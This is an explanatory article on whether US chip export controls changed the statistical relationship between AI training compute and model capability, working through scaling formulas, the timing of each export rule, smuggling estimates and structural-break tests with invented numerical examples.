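# Testing for structural breaks in the relationship between AI training compute and capability after chip export controls

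## What a break in the compute-capability relationship would be

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in this learning, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and the relationship has been regular enough that researchers summarise it with a straight line and use the line to make forecasts. A structural break is a lasting change in the slope or intercept of such a line at some date.

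Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. Sellers need a licence for chips above certain performance limits. The subject here is whether the line relating capability to training compute moved, which is a separate question from whether those developers ended up with less compute.

### Training compute

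For the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, a short formula gives a good approximation:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model reads in training, and C the training compute in FLOP. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the training procedure works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which adds four. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, sets out this count and adds that for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, only the parameters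 in that part count.

Training Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³, FLOP. For comparison, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules treats 10²³ FLOP as typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large dataset.

If a developer publishes its hardware but not its model's size, training compute (C) can be estimated as number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation, where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI puts utilisation at 30–50% for large training runs. Export controls affect C through these terms. Fewer or slower chips reduce C unless the developer trains for longer. Poor connections between chips also reduce C by lowering utilisation, but they do not by themselves change the capability that a given C produces.

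### From benchmark scores to one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which a model scores between 0% and 100%. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by fitting many benchmarks at once:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

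Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The fit gives each model one capability value and each benchmark one difficulty and one slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of why raw benchmark scores are a poor substitute. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty on the index, yet going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The index's unit is arbitrary, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains, so a slope's size is meaningful only in comparison with another slope.

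Epoch AI fits the index to benchmark results alone, without using a model's compute, release date or developer. If compute were built into the index, a break test would be circular. The test would also be circular if it used compute estimates derived from benchmark scores. Epoch AI infers compute this way for some models with undisclosed training details, and it warns analysts in its guide to leave those estimates out of any study of benchmarks and compute. Whatever the analyst does, developers can still tune models to well-known benchmarks. If some began to do so more heavily after 2022, their index scores would rise at a given level of compute with no matching gain in ability.

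### The basic regression

The straight line goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power law in training compute. Some of the paper's trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A power law becomes a straight line when both quantities are logarithms, so analysts work with log₁₀(C). Capability indices also rise in a straight line with log compute, but this is a separate and looser empirical finding.

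The basic compute-capability regression is

capability = a + b log₁₀(C) + time effect + developer effect + error

The level a sets the line's height, and the slope b is the gain in capability from each tenfold increase in compute. The time effect captures whatever raises the capability of all models released in the same period, mainly algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that let later models do more with the same compute. The developer effect captures any lasting advantage or disadvantage a company has. The error is the part of each model's capability that the other terms don't explain. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate an equation of this form in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using a transformed score on a single benchmark instead of an index.

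Take an invented pair of models from one developer, released in the same month, so that the time and developer effects are the same for both. The smaller used 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 120. The larger used 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 130. Ten times the compute brought ten points, so b is 10, and the line is

capability = 120 + 10 × (log₁₀(C) − 24)

Subtracting 24 makes *a* the score of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Without the subtraction, *a* would be the score of a model trained with a single operation, here −120. Lowering *b* from 10 to 7 while holding *a* fixed would then lower the score of the 10²⁴ FLOP model by 72 points, which is not what people mean by a change of slope.

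A slope of ten is invented but plausible. Ho and colleagues estimated slopes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average of their estimates is roughly ten ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, after rescaling with the index's two anchor models. This conversion is crude, and the highest of the three estimates is two-thirds above the lowest.

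### Four changes that produce the same score

Suppose the developer trains a new pair of models after the controls take effect, and the larger one scores 127 instead of 130. Algorithmic progress aside, at least four changes could explain the three-point shortfall.

| What changed | Smaller model | Larger model | The line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10²⁴ FLOP, 120 | 10²⁵ FLOP, 130 | a = 120, b = 10 |
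| Compute halves | 5 × 10²³ FLOP, 117 | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 127 | unchanged |
| Level falls by 3 | 10²⁴ FLOP, 117 | 10²⁵ FLOP, 127 | a = 117, b = 10 |
| Slope falls to 7 | 10²⁴ FLOP, 120 | 10²⁵ FLOP, 127 | a = 120, b = 7 |
| Errors grow | 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps 122 | 10²⁵ FLOP, perhaps 127 | unchanged |

If the developer has half the chips and trains for the same time, both models get half the compute. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, so each model loses three points. The developer has moved down an unchanged curve, as one would expect if chip controls worked and had no other effect. Chinese capability could fall a long way like this without any break in the relationship.

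A level break at full compute gives the same two scores, 117 and 127, as the loss of chips. Only the compute figures distinguish the two cases, so an analyst with good scores and bad compute data cannot tell a developer that lost half its hardware from one that kept all its hardware but became worse at using it. The size of a level break can also be expressed as a change in compute. Three points divided by a slope of ten is 0.3, and 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2, so the developer performs as if it had about 0.5 times its actual compute. This multiple is the compute-equivalent factor. A break can also be upward, and a developer that gained three points at a given level of compute would have a factor of about 2.

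With a slope break, the drop in score grows with training compute. The smaller model's score is unchanged, the larger model's falls by three points, and a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would score 134 instead of the 140 given by the old line. These drops are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 0.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP and by 0.25 at 10²⁶. Someone who saw only the larger model could not tell whether the level or the slope had fallen.

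Finally, models may scatter more widely around the line without any change in a or b, the only changes that count as a break in the relationship. If the standard deviation of the errors rises from one point to three, a score of 127 goes from a very rare miss to an ordinary one. This might happen if developers tried many ways of coping with a shortage and only some worked. The wider scatter does not change the average return to compute, but it makes a real break harder to detect.

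The best-known level shift had nothing to do with trade. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) predicted that the best use of the compute spent on an earlier model, Gopher, would be a model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the training tokens. Under C = 6ND the two changes cancel, so compute stays the same. The researchers trained that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. Discoveries of this kind eventually reach everyone, and the time effect is meant to absorb them, but it may not do so completely. Ho and colleagues warn that algorithmic progress could also change the slope, with larger compute savings at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they did not have enough data to check.

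### Why a policy could move the line

A trade rule might affect a or b, though it is not obvious why it should. The classic argument comes from the macroeconomist Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Forecasters at the time estimated a model's parameters from past data, then predicted the effects of a new policy by changing the policy variables and holding the parameters fixed. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise people's decisions, and people make the best decisions they can in their circumstances, which include policy. When policy changes, their decisions change, and so do the parameters. A good forecasting record under the old policy doesn't show that the parameters will hold under a new one, because it dates from a time when people had no reason to decide differently.

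One of Lucas's examples shows how large the error can be. Earlier work estimated how a tax credit affects firms' investment by assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. But if firms expect it to disappear, they have a reason to invest while it lasts. In Lucas's simple model, with a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15%, a frequent but always short-lived credit raises the desired stock of equipment about seven times as much as a permanent one of the same size.

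A structural parameter, in this sense, is one that stays the same when policy changes. Many estimated coefficients mix structural and non-structural parts. The slope Lucas derived between surprise inflation and output is the product of two numbers. One reflects tastes and technology and should be fairly stable. The other depends on how volatile overall demand is, so it changes when the government manages demand differently.

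The compute slope has a similar make-up. Part of it is technical and reflects how much a given network design, trained on given data, improves as the training run grows. An export rule cannot alter that part, which is about as close to structural as anything in this field. But the regression also depends on which models developers build, which methods they use, and which models they publish details about. A chip shortage can affect all of these choices.

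A chip shortage could change which models developers train. *Chinchilla*'s ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers deliberately train small models on far more tokens than this to make them cheap to run. Running models also takes chips, so a developer short of them has an extra reason to choose small, heavily trained models, which score lower than the same training compute could have achieved. The developer's level of capability for a given amount of training compute would fall even though its engineers had become no less skilled.

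Efficiency gains could have the opposite effect, since scarce compute gives developers more reason to research ways of saving it. So could distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The model's capability then comes partly from compute that someone else used, which the developer's own C does not include. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason. If the controls encouraged distillation, a regression that kept such models would show an upward level break, which a reader could easily mistake for better methods.

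A developer with reasons to keep quiet about its chips may stop reporting hardware, parameters or tokens. Its models then drop out of the data or are included with guesses in place of reported figures. If the developers that stop reporting are unusually efficient, the line fitted to the remaining models shows lower capability at a given level of compute, even though no model has changed.

Lucas made two qualifications that also apply here. First, technological change can move parameters without a change in policy, so a shift after October 2022 does not show that the controls caused it. Second, he expected responses to be predictable only where people understand the policy as a settled rule. When a government makes a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people learn the policy gradually, and the parameters drift in ways that no one can predict from past data. The US government has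 revised the chip controls several times, so a slow or irregular change is at least as plausible as a sudden change at a single date.

### What depends on a stable line

To forecast Chinese capability from chip counts, an analyst estimates how many chips a developer has, converts them to training compute, and reads the capability off a line fitted to past models. On the invented line above, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute should trail by ten points. If the chip shortage has since raised that developer's level by three points, the true gap is seven, and the forecast is wrong even if the chip count is exact.

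Evaluations of the controls make the same assumption. To estimate how much capability the controls took from Chinese developers, an analyst multiplies b by the logarithm of the ratio of the compute they would have had without the controls to the compute they had. The estimate is too high if scarcity made the developers more efficient with compute, and too low if it made them less efficient.

A break would matter for the conclusion Mertens and colleagues draw from their regression, that developers without superior access to compute "are likely to fall behind at the frontier". That conclusion may well be right, but their 809 models date from October 2022 to March 2025, so the data include no period before the controls to compare with the regression line.

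## What the controls restricted, and when an effect could reach released models

An analyst comparing models from before and after the controls needs a date that divides them. October 2022 is probably the wrong one, because the first rule still let Chinese developers buy chips that did arithmetic as fast as the banned ones. Later rules restricted different products at different times, and the government has since reversed some of those rules. Each change could affect released models only after months of building and training.

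### Which chips each rule covered

The first chip rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, released it on 7 October 2022, and the chip limits took effect on 21 October. A chip needed a licence for China only if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and reach a processing score of 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The bureau presumed it would refuse most applications.

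Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training large models, met both conditions. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and a transfer rate of exactly 600. The H100 performs 989 trillion such operations per second, which gives it a score of 15,824, and has a transfer rate of 900.

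The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could exempt a chip by slowing its connections alone. It did this with the A800 and the H800. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the US policy research organisation RAND, attributes their exemption to errors in the rule's specification. The H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

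The first rule did not limit peak speed or the number of chips. It could reduce training compute only by lowering utilisation, since chips with slower connections spend more time waiting for data. If utilisation fell from 40% to 35%, training compute would drop by an eighth. At ten ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, that would lower a model's score by about half a point. Nvidia sold both chips to China until late 2023, so for the first year the rule may hardly have changed what Chinese developers could train.

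The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales. The bureau announced it on 17 October 2023, with effect from 17 November, to cover chips that fell below the first limits but were still useful for training advanced AI. It dropped the transfer-rate condition, so a score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. It also set lower limits based on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres:

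| Processing score | Performance density | Treatment of a data-centre chip bound for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | seller must notify the bureau, which can object |
| 1,600 or more, but below 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | seller must notify the bureau, which can object |

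A chip with a score of 2,400 could avoid all four rows only if its area exceeded 1,500 square millimetres, which is larger than a factory can print in one piece. In practice, the ceiling for unrestricted sales was just under 2,400, or 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% of the H100's speed. Nvidia designed a new chip for the Chinese market, the H20, to comply.

This was the first rule to reduce peak speed. A developer that had planned on H800s and received the same number of chips at the new ceiling would lose about 85% of its training compute, which is worth roughly eight ECI points. It could compensate by buying more chips, but that would cost more. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them, and together they matched about 220,000 H100s in arithmetic speed.

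On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Huawei and other Chinese chip designers need this memory for their own products, but the rule did not cut Chinese buyers off from any Nvidia chip. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had unknowingly made processors for Huawei through another Chinese company.

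The AI Diffusion Rule, also from January 2025, would have extended licensing to most of the world from 15 May. The government withdrew it before then, so it never restricted Chinese buyers, but it may still have affected purchases. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* links the rise partly to customers buying before the rule was due to apply.

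In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, and sales stopped. The US government reversed this policy in July, but China then restricted H20 imports and the trade did not resume. An analyst who coded July 2025 as the end of the restriction, based on the change in American policy, would be wrong about the supply of chips.

The H200 raises the same difficulty. It has the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory, and in December 2025 the US government said it would allow sales to China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that the company was starting up production for Chinese customers. Starting production does not mean that chips have been delivered, and in April Epoch AI still considered the effect of the looser rules on legal shipments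 uncertain. Any relief should date from when the chips arrive.

### From a rule to a released model

Developers can keep using the chips they bought before an export rule took effect. For example, 10,000 H800s bought before November 2023 can perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 30% utilisation, and they can do it again the next year. Denain and Wu assume H800s were used when they estimate the cost of training Chinese models released in 2025, more than a year after the ban. A rule first affects a developer's next, larger cluster, which is built smaller than planned or not at all.

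The delay before an effect of the controls appears in a released model is the total time taken by several steps. The ranges below are deliberately wide working assumptions.

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Last deliveries arrive and spare stock runs out | 0 months | 12 months |
| Developer builds the cluster | 2 | 6 |
| Developer trains the model | 2 | 4 |
| Developer tunes, tests and releases it | 1 | 3 |
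| Total | 5 | 25 |

One published figure for the later steps comes from Denain and Wu, who match a company's research spending to the models it releases one quarter later. That lag fits the short end of the range. One company they study, MiniMax, does all its research on rented cloud servers. It has no cluster to build, so a shortage could affect it sooner.

Stockpiling is the least certain step. When companies asked for more notice of new rules, the bureau answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. It gave two weeks' notice of the first chip limits and a month's notice of the second. News of the memory restrictions got out in July 2024, five months before they were imposed, and RAND reports that Chinese firms bought enough memory to last "the next few years". If the stockpile lasts at least two years, the shortage starts around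 December 2026 at the earliest and cannot affect released models before mid-2027.

Adding the delays to the rules' effective dates gives a window for the first affected releases. Loosening the controls can have an effect before existing chip stocks run out, so the delay for the H200 includes only the last three steps and is 5 to 13 months.

| Change | In force | Lost or regained | First affected releases |
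|---|---|---|---|
| First chip rule | 21 October 2022 | lost A100 and H100, kept A800 and H800 | March 2023 to November 2024 |
| Second chip rule | 17 November 2023 | lost A800 and H800, kept H20 | April 2024 to December 2025 |
| Memory rule | December 2024 | lost imported high-bandwidth memory | mid-2027 at the earliest |
| AI Diffusion Rule | never | nothing | none |
| H20 licence rule | April 2025 | lost H20 | September 2025 to May 2027 |
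| H20 reversal | July 2025 | regained H20 on paper only | none |
| H200 sales | on delivery, March 2026 at the earliest | regained H100-class speed | August 2026 to April 2027, or later |

A chip shortage could not have caused a break as early as October 2022, so a test that finds one then has probably detected something else. The second chip rule's window, which opens in April 2024, is the strongest candidate because that rule was the first to cut arithmetic speed. But this window overlaps the first rule's window for eight months and the H20 window for four, so even a precisely dated break would often be consistent with two rules.

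### Smuggling, rented servers and Chinese chips

All of these windows depend on the rules having worked. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all AI compute in the country.

The estimate blends two calculations. The first adds up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for allegations that may be false or chips that never arrived, and scales up for undetected cases. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed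 imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diversion, which by itself allows an eightfold range in the total.

The second calculation multiplies the number of grey-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each one handles in a year. Its central estimate is 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the first. The two estimates agree fairly well but aren't fully independent, because some chips probably appear in both.

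The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, making up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a central estimate of 10%. In Epoch AI's figures, the smuggled flow tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, the year when the legal rules were tightest. The 2025 flow has more than twice the total arithmetic speed of all the H20s China legally imported before the licence rule.

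Trade statistics can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the Supermicro case's ratio of chips to dollars, the full $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the central smuggling estimate. The gap does not prove smuggling, since two countries can record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone, though smugglers use those zones too. In June 2026, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers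 with advanced AI chips in the airport's free-trade zone, apparently on their way to another Asian country.

Chinese developers can also use restricted chips without importing them. US rules generally permit them to rent servers abroad, and Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its smuggling estimate. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. There is no public figure for the total compute rented this way. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud companies don't publish a total, if they keep one.

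Rented compute matters to a break test mainly because it can be mismeasured. Training compute counts operations wherever they run, so a developer's own report should include those run on rented chips. An analyst who estimates C from the number of chips in China will set it too low, and the model will look surprisingly good for its compute. The regression will then show an upward level break caused by the undercount.

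The supply of Chinese chips is harder to estimate. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B processors in 2024, while buyers in China legally received about a million processors from Nvidia, according to Blablová and Rahman. TSMC in Taiwan may have contributed more. RAND estimates that TSMC made about 3 million processor dies for Huawei, equivalent to a million H100s, while Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate of more than 2 million dies. RAND's figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that legal imports and domestic production totaled about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But many of the dies may not have been in working chips by then.

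Few developers had used these chips to train the models included in a regression. Blablová and Rahman's data cover 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, over 90% of which were trained on Western hardware. Huawei's software is reportedly unstable and poorly documented, which makes large training runs costly. ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to serve users on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. A domestic chip used to serve users can therefore add to training compute by freeing an Nvidia chip for training.

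### Experiments and users before the final run

According to RAND, Chinese models can be competitive because a developer can protect the compute for its most important project. Companies use only a fraction of their compute to train a frontier model. With fewer chips, a country can still train a few strong models, but it can support fewer leading developers, test fewer ideas and serve fewer users. If so, the controls would limit total compute well before they limited any one training run.

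Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs for the two companies' released models and compared it with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Developer and period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs |
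|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only 15 times as much on final training runs. Scaling down OpenAI's training compute in proportion to research compute spending would therefore underestimate MiniMax's by a factor of more than two, equivalent to almost four ECI points.

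The figures also show that a developer can protect a final run from a large loss of chips. Suppose it devotes 12 of every 100 units of research compute to final runs and then loses half its chips. It can keep all 12 units if it cuts everything else from 88 to 38. Its next model then has the same training compute as before, so the loss does not appear in C. But the developer has run less than half as many experiments, and if its methods suffer, the model scores lower at the same C. The shortage then produces a downward level break instead of the expected move down an unchanged curve.

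Whether methods do suffer is an open question. Denain and Wu point out that a developer behind the frontier can skip many experiments by learning from publications and rumours or by training on a leading model's outputs. MiniMax's high share for final runs fits that account, though it falls to about 12% without the company's video models. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, because it is close to OpenAI's. The shares measure spending, and experiments usually get less computing per dollar than final runs. The data show that there was room to protect final runs, but with only three companies and no figures from before the controls, they can't show that the controls led any developer to do so.

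RAND also expects the protection to weaken as training runs grow. Matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's best, with more power and more difficult engineering. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by generating answers and receiving scores for them, so much of the work resembles serving users, which the H20 does well. As developers do more reinforcement learning, losing the H20, a chip sold mainly for running models, also reduces the compute they have for training.

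### A dose instead of a date

The simplest break test adds a dummy variable that equals 0 for models released before October 2022 and 1 for those released after, so it treats every later Chinese model as equally restricted. One rough alternative is the speed of the fastest Nvidia chip that China could legally import, as a share of the fastest available elsewhere. In 16-bit arithmetic, this share was 100% under the first rule because the H800 matched the H100. It fell to about 15% in November 2023, and to 7% after the B200 came out in 2024. The H20 licence rule lowered it further. H200 deliveries would raise it to about 40%, measured against the newer B300.

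A dummy for the whole period estimates only the average effect. Suppose the shortage lowers the score of every affected model by three points, starting in April 2024, and that developers release models at a steady rate from October 2022 to October 2026. Models released in the first 18 of those 48 months are unaffected, so the dummy's coefficient is about −1.9 instead of −3. If H200s then arrive and the shortage eases, the coefficient moves closer to zero, even though the effect of a given shortage hasn't changed.

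The controls also restrict developers to different degrees on the same day. One may own a large cluster of H800s while another rents servers in Malaysia and a third pays grey-market prices. The legal ceiling is the same for all of them, so a variable based only on the rules will be wrong for most developers. The error will be larger in 2025, when smuggling had tripled, than in 2024.

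## The statistical tests and what each can detect

A break test compares two ways of fitting capability to compute for the same AI models, one with a single line throughout and one with a line that changes at some date. The tests differ mainly in how they choose that date and in how much better the second fit must be to count as evidence of a break.

### One line or two

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, considered an analyst who has fitted a regression and wants to know whether some additional observations belong to it. If there are enough new observations to fit a line of their own, the analyst fits one line to all the models, then separate lines to the models before and after the date. For each fit, the analyst squares the distance between every score and its line and adds up the squares. The test statistic is

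F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − 2k)]

S₁ is the sum of squared residuals from the single line, S₂ is the combined sum from the two separate lines, k is the number of coefficients in each line, and n is the number of models. Two lines always fit at least as well as one. The numerator is the improvement per extra coefficient and the denominator is the remaining scatter, so without a break F should be near 1.

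Take ten invented models, five from each side of a known date:

| Training compute | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 111 | 106 |
| 3.2 × 10²³ | 115 | 112 |
| 10²⁴ | 118 | 119 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 125 | 122 |
| 10²⁵ | 131 | 126 |

The best single line passes through 118.5 at 10²⁴ FLOP and has a residual sum of squares of 34.5. The separate lines pass through 120 and 117 at that compute, both with a slope of ten, and have a combined residual sum of squares of 12. F is therefore (22.5 / 2) / (12 / 6), or 5.6. With two coefficients tested and six residual degrees of freedom, F would exceed 5.14 only 5% of the time if there were no break, so the analyst rejects the single line.

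The same test can be written as one regression:

capability = a + bx + gD + hDx + error

Here x is log₁₀(C) − 24, and D is a dummy for models released after the date. The coefficient g is the level break at 10²⁴ FLOP, and h is the slope break. Testing whether both are zero gives the same F as before, but the analyst can also test them one at a time. In the example, g is −3 with a standard error of 0.9, which is clear evidence of a lower level at 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate of h is zero, but its 95% interval runs from −3.1 to 3.1, so the data from these ten models are also consistent with a fall in the slope from 10 to 7.

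Reporting only "no significant slope break" would hide that. Hansen criticises the related habit of keeping a break in the model only if its test is significant, because the resulting estimates can have large errors. Reporting g and h with their intervals, whatever the test result, avoids the problem.

This regression can include developer effects and a time trend, both held constant across the date. Holding them constant leaves fewer coefficients to test and makes the test more powerful, provided they did not change at that date.

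### Searching for the date

If the break date is unknown, the analyst can run the Chow test at every plausible date and keep the largest F. Quandt proposed this in 1960, according to the open textbook chapter *Nonstationarity II*. It is hard to decide how large that F must be to indicate a break, because trying many dates gives the analyst many chances to find an improvement in fit by luck.

Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, derived the large-sample distribution of the maximum test statistic across candidate break dates. The usual tables don't apply to this maximum because the break date exists only if there is a break. Without one, the estimated date is wherever the noise looks most like a break.

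The search has to leave out dates near the ends, where one of the two lines would rest on very few observations. Common practice trims 15% of the sample from each end. These are the 5% critical values from the corrected table that Andrews (2003) published:

| Coefficients tested | One known date | Search of middle 20% | Search of middle 70% | Search of middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.79 | 6.40 | 8.68 | 9.71 |
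| 2 | 5.97 | 9.13 | 11.72 | 12.80 |
| 3 | 7.82 | 11.35 | 14.13 | 15.36 |

The values apply to the Wald statistic, which in the simplest case is F multiplied by the number of coefficients tested. Andrews obtained them by simulation, so the first is 3.79 rather than the exact 3.84. For one coefficient, the usual search raises the critical value from about 3.8 to 8.7, the same increase as correcting for about 16 independent tests. The search covers many more than 16 dates, but neighbouring dates split the models in nearly the same way, so their results are closely related.

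Suppose the F of 5.6 in the example was the largest found in a search. Doubled, it is 11.25, just short of the 11.72 required, so the analyst can no longer reject the hypothesis of no break. An analyst who had decided beforehand to allow only a level break would get 13.1, against a threshold of 8.68, and would reject it. But ten models are far too few for either threshold to be reliable. Hansen (2012) warns in the lectures *Structural Breaks* that searching finds far too many breaks in small samples. Epoch AI also chose the breakpoints in its capability trends by finding the best-fitting date, so they need the same allowance for searching.

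The best-fitting date is itself uncertain. For a level break with independent errors of constant variance, the standard 95% interval is

estimated date ± 11 × (error variance / break size²)

measured in models. If the break is three points and the errors have a standard deviation of three, the interval extends 11 models on each side. With a standard deviation of five, it extends 31. At two releases a month, that is 15 months either way, enough to cover effects of more than one chip rule.

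Standard confidence intervals for a break date may be too narrow. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, report that these intervals contain the true date less often than they should when the break is small. Alternatives with better coverage can be very wide. In Hansen's example, a possible break in US economic growth, the standard 90% interval runs from 1979 to 1982 and an alternative runs from 1981 to 2011.

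The test also rejects if the coefficients drift slowly, and it still returns a single date, so a significant maximum doesn't show that the change was sudden.

### What a policy date buys and costs

A level break at a date taken from the policy is significant if the estimate is at least about 2.0 standard errors from zero. Searching for the date across the middle 70% of the sample raises that threshold to 2.9, so the break must be about 50% larger to be detected in the same set of AI models.

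The saving depends on having the right date, because a date that is too early dilutes the estimate, as with the October 2022 dummy described earlier. Suppose again that the controls lower the level from April 2024, with models appearing at a steady rate from October 2020 to October 2026. The table gives the size a break would need for a roughly even chance of detection, in units of the standard error at the correct date:

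| Date tested | Break needed |
|---|---|
| April 2024, the correct date | 2.0 |
| November 2023, when the second rule took effect | 2.3 |
| Search from April 2024 to December 2025 | 2.7 |
| Search of the middle 70% | 2.9 |
| October 2022, when the first rule took effect | 3.3 |

Assuming a break date that is wrong by five months reduces a test's power only slightly, but assuming October 2022 gives less power than searching for an unknown date. Searching only the window in which the second rule could first have affected models is a reasonable compromise, although it recovers less power than one might expect, because most of the loss from searching comes with the first few candidate dates.

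These figures assume that the analyst chose the break date before looking at the scores. An analyst who sees a dip in a chart and picks the nearest export rule, or who tests each rule in turn and reports the one that gives a significant result, has in effect searched for the date and needs the higher threshold.

A significant result at a policy date can also come from a change at some other date. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, give this as the reason treating the date as unknown has become common. If Chinese capability at a given level of compute had risen in early 2025 for unrelated reasons, a dummy starting in April 2024 would pick up much of the rise. Running both known-date and unknown-date tests helps, because a break at the policy date is more convincing if the best date from an unrestricted search is nearby.

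### Several breaks and gradual change

The chip controls may have caused more than one break. The second rule might have lowered the level in 2024, and smuggled chips or new methods might have raised it again later. Suppose the level falls by three points for the middle third of the models and then recovers. A single-break test can at best split off one of the outer thirds, which leaves affected and unaffected models mixed on the other side and makes the break appear to be only 1.5 points.

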